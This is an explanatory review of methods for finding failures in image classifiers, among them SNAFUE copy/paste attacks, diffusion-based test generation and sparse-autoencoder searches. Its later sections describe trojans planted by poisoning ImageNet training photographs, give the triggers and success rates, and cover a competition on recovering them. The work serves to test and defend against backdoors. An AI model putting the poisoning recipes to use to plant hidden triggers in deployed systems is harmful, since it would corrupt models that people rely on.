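In the traffic light attack on bees, a person had to think of an object that resembled the synthetic patches. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates this step. Its method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), searches a large collection of pictures for those that affect the classifier in much the same way as the synthetic patches, then tests them. A person is needed only at the end, to work out what the successful pictures have in common.

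### From synthetic patches to natural pictures

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target classes, the program uses an image generator to make 30 synthetic patches, much as in the work on bees and flies, and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best.

It then runs these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier, one at a time, and records the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. This list of activations is the picture's embedding. The natural pictures came from ImageNet, a reduced version of it called TinyImageNet, and two collections of surfaces, textures and objects. They needed no labels. (The sizes given for the separate collections add up to only 245,457, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

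The penultimate layer is a sensible place to compare pictures because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so two pictures with similar embeddings get similar scores for every class. If a synthetic patch makes the classifier more likely to label an envelope as a "carton", a photograph with nearly the same embedding should have the same effect.

The ten patches do not activate every neuron equally, so the program gives more weight to neurons that they activate consistently:

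weight = 1 − (standard deviation ÷ mean), or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose the layer has only three neurons, and two patches produce activations of (4, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 6). The first neuron's activation is the same for both patches, so its weight is 1. The second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a weight of 0.53. The third varies so much that its weight is 0. After weighting, the patches' embeddings are (4, 1.1, 0) and (4, 2.1, 0). The table gives the cosine similarity between each of two invented natural pictures and the patch closer to it.

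| Natural picture | Activations | Highest similarity before weighting | Highest similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6, 2, 3 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Lamp | 2, 3, 6 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Without the weights, the lamp would rank first because of a neuron that only one of the patches activates. With them, the cat does.

Casper and colleagues also try to give more effective patches more influence by multiplying each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 for the weakest patch and 1 for the strongest. As the paper describes it, this scaling does almost nothing, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. It only removes the weakest patch, whose embedding is multiplied by 0.

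The program ranks the natural pictures by their highest similarity to any of the patches. It skips a picture if the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers for it, because otherwise a search for "carton" would return many pictures of cartons. It pastes each of the 300 best remaining pictures at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, covering about 15% of each photograph. It keeps the ten pictures that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class as the final natural patches.

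The success rate is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. Subtracting corrects for photographs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, a correction missing from the earlier bee experiment.

### Repeating the nine earlier attacks

Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers: three from the activation atlas, three from MILAN and three from the earlier work with synthetic patches. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases the patches resembled the objects that people had chosen, but SNAFUE also found kinds of object that nobody had reported. Mu and Andreas's igloo was not among the nine because their classifier recognised places.

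People had chosen the nine pairs of classes, often after studying a network's internals, so the replication shows only that a program can find the object once somebody has named the pair. The three MILAN attacks were also easier to repeat, because each had to work on only one photograph.

The original attacks from the atlas targeted GoogLeNet, and those based on synthetic patches targeted a ResNet-50. Similar objects also fooled a ResNet-18, which suggests that networks trained on ImageNet share at least some of these mistakes.

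### Five thousand pairs of similar classes

For a broader search, Casper and colleagues took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes the network most often confused with it as targets. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches, of which 3,451 (6.9%) worked on at least half of the source photographs. Counting only the best patch for each pair, 963 of 5,000 did so. This is 19.3%, although Casper and colleagues report it as 19.5% both here and in their 2023 paper on planted trojans.

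In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This criterion is easy to meet, because each pair allowed 500 combinations of patch and photograph, the network already tended to confuse the two classes, and the patch hid part of the scene.

The 963 patches are better evidence, though the test is somewhat biased in their favour. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the program apparently selected and scored the patches on the same photographs. A patch that would work on a third of all such photographs has about a 1% chance of working on at least half of a random 50, and the program chose from 300 candidates.

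### A control that did better

As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and kept the same proportion of top patches as SNAFUE does. Of these, 10.4% worked on at least half of the source photographs, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches.

The two figures measure different things. If someone pastes a dragonfly into a photograph of a damselfly and the classifier answers "dragonfly", the answer is correct for part of the picture. SNAFUE filters out images that the classifier links to the target, so the control consists largely of images that this filter would remove. The 10.4% is better understood as the effect of pasting in a real example of the target class at this size. SNAFUE's patches reached two thirds of that rate even though most of them showed something other than the target class.

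The filter is not perfect. For the pair "hippopotamus" and "Indian elephant", SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. Some of the 3,451 successes must therefore come from patches that simply resemble the target, but the paper does not report how many.

Patches made from pictures of the target class had hardly any effect in the earlier tests on a ResNet-50, but those patches were smaller, the target classes were random, and nobody selected the most effective patches.

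A more useful control would have been random pictures. The program could have drawn 300 from the filtered collection, pasted them into the same 50 photographs and kept the best ten. The embeddings would be contributing little if 5% of those worked on half the photographs, but would account for most of SNAFUE's success if only 0.5% did.

One of the paper's experiments makes this control more important. On 100 random pairs of classes, testing more natural pictures improved the final patches, but making anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave similar results. Casper and colleagues suggest that the synthetic patches are redundant, with several exploiting the same weakness. They see this as good for speed, but warn that it could also cause the search to miss other weaknesses.

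SNAFUE might not need synthetic patches. It could use the classifier's last-layer weights to calculate how much more each natural picture's embedding supports the target class than the source class, then rank the pictures by that difference. Carter and colleagues used nearly the same quantity to arrange their icons between "grey whale" and "great white shark". The paper does not compare SNAFUE with this simpler ranking.

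### How much work the search saves

Casper and colleagues describe SNAFUE as much more efficient than a brute-force search, which would paste every natural picture into the source photographs. A rough count for a single pair of classes supports this. Training 30 synthetic patches takes 61,440 runs of the classifier if each patch needs 64 batches of 32 pasted images, as the paper appears to mean. Testing 300 natural pictures on 50 photographs adds 15,000 runs, for a total of about 76,000. Brute force would need 13.3 million runs, about 170 times as many.

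But each brute-force run also records the classifier's score for every other class, so the 13.3 million runs would cover all 999 possible targets for that source. SNAFUE has to make new synthetic patches for each target. It still needs about 35 times fewer runs than brute force for five targets per source, as in the large experiment, but it would need nearly six times as many for all 999.

Random sampling is also a stronger baseline than brute force. With the compute used for one SNAFUE search, a tester could paste about 1,500 random pictures into the same 50 photographs, and probably more, since training the synthetic patches also requires calculating gradients. The target-class patches in the control needed even less compute, because they required no synthetic patches, and they fooled the classifier more often. A tester who only wanted wrong answers would do better with those. SNAFUE is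 useful if it finds mistakes that a person would not have predicted, but the experiments did not measure how many of its successes were unpredictable in this way.

### From clothing to traffic

To test unrelated classes, Casper and colleagues used ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign", as targets. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and they were interested in how a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian.

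Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source photographs. For 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one patch worked on at least one photograph, and 54% of all patches worked on at least one. Even a very weak patch can pass that test, since one that fools the classifier on 1.5% of photographs has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, so a patch can make this classifier label a picture of clothes as traffic. Either ordinary pictures cannot do this reliably, or SNAFUE failed to find the ones that can. Casper and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but a brute-force search on a few of the clothing classes would help decide between them. The result also has limited relevance to driving, because an ImageNet classifier gives one label to a whole photograph, whereas a self-driving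 car has to locate every person in a scene.

### Biased data and learned resemblances

Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons and photocopiers for printers, and patches showing young children made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute the errors with envelopes and tandems to biased training data. Cats often sit in boxes and children often ride tricycles, so the network probably learned from its training photographs to treat them as evidence for those classes. Noodles and woks were an earlier example of this kind of association.

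Other errors seem to come from how the network represents pictures. It treated black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. The birds share a colour pattern with killer whales, much as a baseball's stitching resembles a shark's mouth, even though birds do not usually appear in photographs of killer whales.

SNAFUE does not separate these two kinds of error. The researchers separated them by judgement, without checking the training photographs. One test would be to count the cats in ImageNet's photographs of cartons. Another would be to try the same patches on other networks, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo and the blue water. The distinction matters for repairs, because adding photographs of cartons without cats should help with the envelopes, but it is less obvious which photographs would teach the network to tell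 a bird from a whale.

Other researchers were searching classifiers for errors caused by biased data at about the same time. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) looked for them in combinations of a ResNet-50's internal activations and found that the network associated eucalyptus with koalas, twigs with indigo buntings and forest with mountain bikes. The resulting test collection covers 100 ImageNet classes, including 46 for which an earlier study of neurons had reported no such feature. Larger models make similar mistakes. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks in the background lead CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in front is unrelated to trains. Ordinary test photographs can reveal these errors, as they can the noodle error, but they are much less likely to reveal the errors in the earlier examples with birds and killer whales.

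Some of SNAFUE's results were harder to interpret. For "damselfly" and "dragonfly", the ten patches had little in common. For two dog breeds, the redbone and the vizsla, several patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, but it wasn't clear from looking at them which of these mattered. SNAFUE also can't find an object that isn't in its collection, and may overlook one that is.

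Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the final description. One model captioned each patch, and ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, summarised the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the killer whales it produced "birds" without mentioning black and white, and it found no common theme in the parallel lines. Both models are several generations old, so this step should be easier to automate today.

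### Generated scenes instead of pasted objects

Since SNAFUE, many researchers have replaced pasted photographs with scenes drawn by diffusion models, which can produce realistic pictures from a written prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) guides a diffusion model with quantities taken from the classifier under test. The method can generate pictures that activate a chosen neuron or that make two classifiers disagree as much as possible, and the researchers used it to find systematic errors in zero-shot CLIP.

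*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of adjusting the picture directly. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, a diffusion model generates a picture from the sentence, and the classifier processes the picture. The loss is the negative activation for a neuron inside the network, and the negative log probability for a class output. The gradient runs back through the picture and the sentence to a short list of numbers that steers the choice of words. The gradient becomes very weak over this long path, so a second term in the loss rewards the language model for repeating words that have already worked well.

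The result is a prompt that a person can read. For the class "dog sled", Carnemolla and colleagues visualised the five most active features in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. None of the five included a sled. The dataset they used had already marked all five as spurious, so the method described a known weakness well. They could also have tested the classifier on pictures that show these features but no sled.

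They also compared their prompts with simpler ones on 30 classes, drawing 100 pictures per class. The numbers below are the average number of pictures, out of 100, that strongly activated the target class.

| Prompt | 15 classes with spurious features | 15 classes with relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

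This pattern makes sense because a prompt with the class name produces the object itself, which is enough when the classifier relies on the object and often isn't when it relies on something else. But results varied greatly between classes (standard deviations were 31 to 39 in the first column for the class name and DEXTER), so a 20-point difference across 15 classes could partly be chance.

Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words they found to identify groups of photographs on which a classifier does badly, then retrained it with more emphasis on those groups. The Waterbirds dataset places some water birds on land backgrounds and some land birds on water. Accuracy on its worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%, compared with 89.9% when people had labelled the groups. On CelebA, where few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 91.3%,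 compared with 90.0% with human labels. Researchers had known about both biases for years, and these results do not show that the classifier's internals were necessary. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA using only the classifier's output probabilities.

DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class, or roughly a week for all of ImageNet on one machine. Unlike SNAFUE, it doesn't need a collection of pictures, but it can only suggest objects that the diffusion model can draw. It also searches for whatever activates one class, so it probably wouldn't find an unusual combination, such as a cat next to an envelope, unless someone put the envelope in the prompt.

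Software testers have developed similar tools, some of which make little attempt to interpret the network. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents *HyNeA*, which produces realistic pictures by following a gradient through a diffusion model until the tested network fails. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing methods in a comparable time, but a person still has to work out what caused each failure.

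*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) comes closer to an explanation by changing particular features of generated images. Two models with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features. A vision transformer depended more on broad, low-level properties of the image, while a ResNet depended more on finer details. Retraining on repaired examples raised accuracy on generated borderline faces from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 99.7%.

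Other testing tools use a model's internals without any hypothesis about what they mean. These tools alter pictures to activate as many different neurons as possible, since unusual activations might lead to errors. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) points out that constantly recording activations slows the search, and that some of these tools cannot determine whether the part of the picture they change matters to the classifier's decision.

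### Searching through labelled neurons and sparse features

SNAFUE compares pictures using the embeddings of the classifier under test. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead place the classifier's neurons in CLIP's embedding space. For each neuron, they collect about 30 pictures that activate it strongly, crop them to the relevant part and average their CLIP embeddings. A user can then type a phrase and find the neurons closest to it by cosine similarity.

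This lets a tester check whether a skin cancer classifier has neurons for something irrelevant, and a separate score estimates how much each neuron contributes to a decision. The tool lists suspect neurons, but a tester would still have to make a picture containing what each one responds to and try it on the classifier. CLIP can also introduce mistakes. It tends to respond to text in pictures, so it might mislabel a neuron whose most activating photographs happen to contain lettering.

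Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so other researchers have searched the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 features to look for failures in four image generators. They gave each generator the captions of 10,000 real photographs and compared how strongly each feature was active in the generated and the real pictures:

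δ = σ(mean activation in generated pictures − mean activation in real pictures)

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference. If a feature for bird feeders averaged 3.0 in the real pictures and 0.5 in the generated ones, δ would be σ(−2.5) = 0.08. Bohacek and colleagues count a feature as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

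The generators tended to leave out bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and to overdo palm trees and wood textures. In one example, all four failed to produce a solid white background on a document although the caption asked for it. Only Kandinsky left out a pan. The δ values of two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 and 0.46 with the two unrelated generators, so many failures were specific to a model. The generators did worse on rare features than on common ones.

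This method searches for failures at a large scale and leads to captions that anyone can try. But its features come from DINOv2, a separate vision model, and Bohacek and colleagues treat the generators as black boxes. The method can therefore miss anything that DINOv2 represents badly. A low δ can also result from an incomplete caption, because a generator isn't prompted to draw a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention.

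Sparse autoencoders trained on the tested model itself have so far been more useful for predicting and explaining errors than for creating inputs that cause them. *FailSAE* (2026) uses them to predict when a model that combines images and text will answer wrongly, and to show which features are active when it does. This could help a tester choose which pictures to examine, but it does not produce new ones.

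To build an attack from such features, a tester also needs to know whether they influence the classifier's answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the parts of a photograph where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the classifier's answer more than blurring random parts did. Suppressing the same features inside the network had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. The features were active in parts of the picture that mattered, but the classifier was evidently also using other information from those parts. A tester could still use such a feature to decide where to paste an object, but would have to run the altered photograph through the classifier to learn whether the object affects the answer.

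## Planted trojans: testing the tools where the answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of the pictures that make a classifier mistake an envelope for a carton, so we cannot check what SNAFUE's list leaves out. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 paper by training faults, called trojans, into the network themselves. A trojan makes the network give a wrong answer when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Whoever planted the trojan knows the trigger and can mark a tester's guess right or wrong.

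Casper and colleagues add on their project page that the task resembles real debugging. Ordinary test photographs rarely contain the trigger, so a tester has to work out how the network would treat pictures it hasn't been tested on.

### Twelve faults in one network

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, tampered with a few of the training photographs, and trained the network for two more passes over the whole set. They used three kinds of trigger.

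For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into one photograph in every 3,000 and changed the label to the target class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so they altered only about 430 for each trojan. They varied the patch's colour and position and blurred its edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. For a style trojan, they repainted whole photographs in a texture, such as a jaguar's coat, at the same rate. For a natural-feature trojan, they used a program to find photographs that already contained a feature such as a fork, then changed only the labels, for about one photograph in 1,500.

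| Trigger | Kind | Source class | Target class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8 |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3 |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0 |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0 |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1 |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100 |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0 |
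| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0 |
| Fork | Natural | Any | Cicada | 30.8 |
| Apple | Natural | Any | Bucket | 38.7 |
| Sandwich | Natural | Any | Cellphone | 37.2 |
| Donut | Natural | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8 |

Four of the triggers work only in pictures of one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should have no effect on a teapot. For every wallet picture they relabelled, the researchers also added the star to a picture of something else and kept its correct label, so that the network would learn this distinction. They drew the source and target classes at random. The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

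Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, and this one also learned to associate them with cicadas. These trojans are also the easiest to find without any special tool. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation photographs as in the training set, about 33 of those photographs should contain one, and the network would label about ten of them "cicada". A tester who looked through the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" would find more dinner plates than expected. Only the patch and style triggers can't be found with a test set.

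### Highlighting the pixels that mattered

The first experiment tested saliency methods, also called feature attribution methods, which are among the most widely studied interpretability tools. A saliency method takes one picture and one answer and maps the pixels that contributed most to that answer. It cannot discover a trigger that is missing from the picture, so Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the maps highlighted the patch.

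Each map was scored by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the true outline of the patch. The control was an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Any tool that explains the network's decision should easily beat it.

In tests on the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG19, with the same trojans, ten of the 16 methods did no better on average than the edge detector. Five did slightly better on average, and only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion, one of the oldest and crudest methods, covers one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score for the answer falls. If the "bullfrog" score collapses when the emoji is covered but doesn't change when the sky is covered, the emoji is responsible for the answer.

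The task may have favored occlusion, since a square cover suits a square trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones, and groups of features that act together.

The measure is also slightly unfair to the other methods. A map scores higher for covering the whole patch, but the network may recognise the emoji by its mouth alone. The patch fills about 8% of the picture, and a map that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, even if the network used only that quarter. Even so, a method should at least match an edge detector, which has no information about the network.

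Casper's thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), points out a more basic problem with saliency methods. They explain decisions about particular examples, so they can help diagnose a bug only if someone already has data that triggers it. None of the copy/paste attacks described so far came from a saliency map.

### Reconstructing the trigger from scratch

In the second experiment, the tools had to produce the trigger without any example of it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing feature synthesis methods and two of their own.

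Four of the nine were versions of feature visualisation. Two optimised a picture to activate the output neuron for the target class, and two optimised it to activate neurons in the layer before. In each pair, one version built the picture from waves of different frequencies (the Fourier method) and the other generated it with a small network (the CPPN method). TABOR, which came from computer security, searches for a small pattern that switches the network's answer to the target class. The other four were the ordinary adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues, the feature-level adversaries made with an image generator, a new variant that retrains the generator to produce many different patches, and SNAFUE.

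Each of the nine methods produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They showed these ten to people who had to pick the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. A separate group of 100 people saw the results of each method, and another 100 saw the results of all nine together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

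The table groups the results by kind of trojan, with each figure an average over the trojans of that kind.

| Method | Patch (%) | Style (%) | Natural (%) | All 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
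| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single method got people to 50%. Showing them all 90 pictures brought the average to 49%, which is not significantly better than the 47% for feature-level adversaries alone.

Behind the averages, each method's success varied widely from trojan to trojan. With feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did with the retrained generator, which is nearly the same method. Guessing would have produced a much higher score than 1%, so the generator's pictures must have pointed to one of the wrong answers. For the strawberry, the retrained generator did better, with 69% against 10% for feature-level adversaries. If people had known in advance which method to trust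 for each trojan, they would have averaged 72%. That figure is inflated because it selects the best methods after the results are known, but it suggests that the pictures contained more information than people extracted from a set of 90. Casper and colleagues conclude that testers should assemble a range of methods rather than look for a single best one.

Every tool failed on the style trojans. TABOR had the best average on them, 27%, but Casper and colleagues don't believe that result. TABOR's pictures look like random noise, and people who had to choose something probably chose whatever the noise resembled most. For coloured speckles, that would be the jellybeans, which 45% chose.

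The researchers also tried using CLIP instead of human participants to match the generated pictures to the same eight options. Its average confidence in the correct option was at most 21% for any method, so they recommend continuing to use people for now.

### Did the plain gradient attack do worse?

Ordinary adversarial patches, the plain gradient attack in this comparison, averaged 30%, against 47% for feature-level adversaries. This difference is the most direct measurement so far of what a person gains from restricting the search to pictures that an image generator can produce.

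The gain comes entirely from the natural-feature trojans. On patch trojans, the two methods scored about the same (48% and 51%), and ordinary patches did better on the green star and the strawberry. Among the natural-feature trojans, ordinary patches revealed the fork to 90% of people, but they scored only 1% on the apple, 3% on the sandwich and 6% on the donut. Feature-level adversaries scored between 61% and 99% on those three.

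A plausible reason is that a patch trojan always uses the same picture, so a search over pixels can find its colours and outline. Sandwiches vary, so the network learns a looser pattern, which a pixel search can match with a texture that nobody would recognise as food. A generator trained on photographs is more likely to match it with something that looks like food. The choice of triggers may also have helped. Casper and colleagues made sure that the natural triggers were not ImageNet classes, but ImageNet does have classes for Granny Smith apples, cheeseburgers and bagels, so a generator trained on it has already learned to produce very similar images.

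Twelve trojans are too few to settle the question. The average difference of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 12 points across trojans, so a different twelve could easily have narrowed or closed the gap. Adding participants would not help much, because the variation comes from differences between the triggers.

### Inner neurons helped less than the output

The results for inner neurons are discouraging for the idea of finding triggers by looking inside a network. With the CPPN method, 37% of people found the trigger from pictures of the output neuron, but only 24% found it from pictures of inner neurons. With the Fourier method, neither kind of picture helped.

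Casper and colleagues offer two explanations. A network probably recognises a trigger by a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single neuron's picture will show it. Anyone who looks at ten neurons will also see many features unrelated to the trojan.

The way they picked the neurons may have made things worse. They ran ordinary validation photographs through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score the most on average. Doubling an activation has little effect if it is close to zero. Suppose one neuron responds only to smiley faces and has a weight of 2 for "bullfrog", while another responds to wet green skin and has a weight of 0.5. On ordinary photographs, their average activations might be 0.01 and 0.4. Doubling them adds 0.02 and 0.2 to the score, so the procedure picks the wet-skin neuron, although the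 smiley-face neuron carries the trojan. Ranking the neurons by weight alone, or by their highest activation on the synthetic patches, would have avoided this.

The result therefore counts against one way of choosing and visualizing single neurons, but is weaker evidence about methods that use internal activations differently. SNAFUE, which compares whole lists of activations, did well on natural features. It was less reliable when Casper and colleagues hid the four real patch triggers among its candidate images, since only two reached its final ten.

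### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then held a competition whose main challenge was to beat the 49% record on the same 12 trojans, with a new panel of 100 people for each entry. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, which arrived between September 2023 and March 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, Yun's team came first and set a new record, followed by Moore's team, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow.

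Yun's team improved the method that retrains an image generator. They made patches in several training runs, kept the most effective ones, and judged which patches reflected the trojan by comparing the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's.

Moore's team made a patch by gradient search, with a penalty for resembling the target class. A model based on CLIP described the patch, and a diffusion model used both the patch and the description to generate a cleaner version. The captions that Moore and Shriver published show how well the method identifies triggers without multiple-choice options. The caption for the smiley emoji mentions a yellow object with a face, and those for the clownfish, green star, fork and donut name the trigger. The caption for the sandwich describes a hamburger. All four captions for style trojans are wrong, and the one for the jaguar texture describes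 a dog standing in grass. The target class there was the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the search had apparently produced a patch that resembled the target class despite the penalty.

Tagade and Rumbelow had the same difficulty. They optimised pixels to activate the output neuron, with very few constraints, so that the pictures would show what the network had learned rather than a generator's biases. Maximising the class score mostly produced the class's ordinary features, which obscured the trojan. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the pictures, but report that the problem remained.

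The second challenge was a better test. Casper and colleagues had planted four more natural-feature trojans and kept the triggers secret. Entrants could use any method to identify the triggers, and each entrant had one guess per trojan.

| Entrant | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
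| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen right answers out of 20 is impressive, because these triggers worked on only 17.6% to 40.0% of pictures and the entrants had no list of options to choose from. Several wrong guesses seem to describe the target class, since barrels and baskets look like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Nguyen, who got one right, used SNAFUE unmodified.

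The secret trojans also rule out the objection that entrants could tune their methods to known answers. Everyone knew the first 12 triggers while developing their methods and could adjust the settings until the right objects appeared, but nobody could do that for a secret trigger such as the spoon. All four secret triggers were natural features, though, so the competition has no comparable blind test for patches or styles.

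### Naming the trigger without drawing it

Nicolson's entry produced words instead of pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, describe how it works. They run photographs through both CLIP and the network under test, and train a simple linear function h that converts CLIP's output into the network's activations in the penultimate layer. Since CLIP represents words and pictures in the same space, h also converts a word into a list of activations. The network's sensitivity to concept c for class k is then

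sensitivity = h(CLIP's output for c) · ∇ logit(k)

In the penultimate layer, the gradient ∇ logit(k) is the list of weights that connect the neurons to class k. Suppose "potted plant" converts to activations of (0.1, 0.3, 0.8), and the weights for "punching bag" are (0.5, −0.2, 0.9). The sensitivity is 0.05 − 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.71. This calculation doesn't require a photograph of a plant, and trying another word is quick.

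A high sensitivity may be reasonable, as with "boxing gloves". To pick out the trojans automatically, Nicolson therefore calculated the same quantity for an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for words to which only the trojaned network was sensitive. If the ordinary network's weights were (0.5, −0.2, 0), its sensitivity to "potted plant" would be −0.01, and the difference of 0.72 between the two networks would put that phrase near the top of the list.

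This only works if a person or a program suggests the right word. Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class, which works well for objects like spoons and chairs but is less likely to produce "green star", and even less likely to produce a texture.

Nicolson and colleagues also planted a more realistic fault. From a set of chest X-rays, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that a collapsed lung always came with a device. They then trained a network on the remaining data to recognise five findings. They tested 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports and looked at the 50 to which the network's "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive. Of these, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 of 50 for a network trained on all the patients.

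The 13 are interesting because nobody planted them. Patients with collapsed lungs often have tubes, so the ordinary network may have learned a weaker form of the same association. However, Nicolson and colleagues warn that errors in the conversion from CLIP or noise in the gradients could also produce irrelevant sentences.

Ordinary testing gave only a faint warning. The usual measure is the probability that the network ranks a patient with the finding above a patient without it. For collapsed lungs, this fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the normal test set. On a test set with the same bias as the training data, it rose to 0.81, so a hospital that collected its training and test data the same way would have thought the biased network was better. Splitting the patients by whether they had a device would have exposed the fault, but only someone who already suspected the devices would think of that.

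### The help of a clean network

The two entries that found all four secret triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, and no other entry is described as doing so. This comparison makes the task much easier. Even a network that nobody has tampered with has adversarial patches, and a search for a trigger may find one of those instead. *DISTIL* (2025), which proposes reconstructing triggers with a diffusion model, criticizes earlier methods for giving no assurance that the pattern they recover is more than an adversarial perturbation. A clean network helps to distinguish triggers from such perturbations, because a pattern that fools only the trojaned network is probably related to the tampering.

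Someone who downloads a modified version of a public model could make this comparison. It would not help with the traffic light that makes a network mistake a bee for a fly, because no version of that network is known to be free of the mistake. A second network trained on the same photographs may well have learned it too, and comparing the two would not reveal failures they share.

Even with clean networks for comparison, visualisations can miss a fault. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained some networks normally and others with an abnormality such as a backdoor, then tested whether common visualisation methods gave noticeably different results for the abnormal ones. The results differed for networks that behaved very strangely, but often not for those with subtler faults. The methods also often failed to identify the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour.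 The study measured these differences without human participants, so the failure lay in the visualisations rather than in how people read them.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a game. One team trains two similar image classifiers, one with a hidden fault, and another team tries to identify the faulty one. Methods based on adversarial attacks succeeded every time, though with hints about the fault, while other techniques gave mixed results. The best tools in the 2023 benchmark also came from research on attacks. However, identifying the faulty classifier is easier than naming a trigger such as a spoon, especially with hints.

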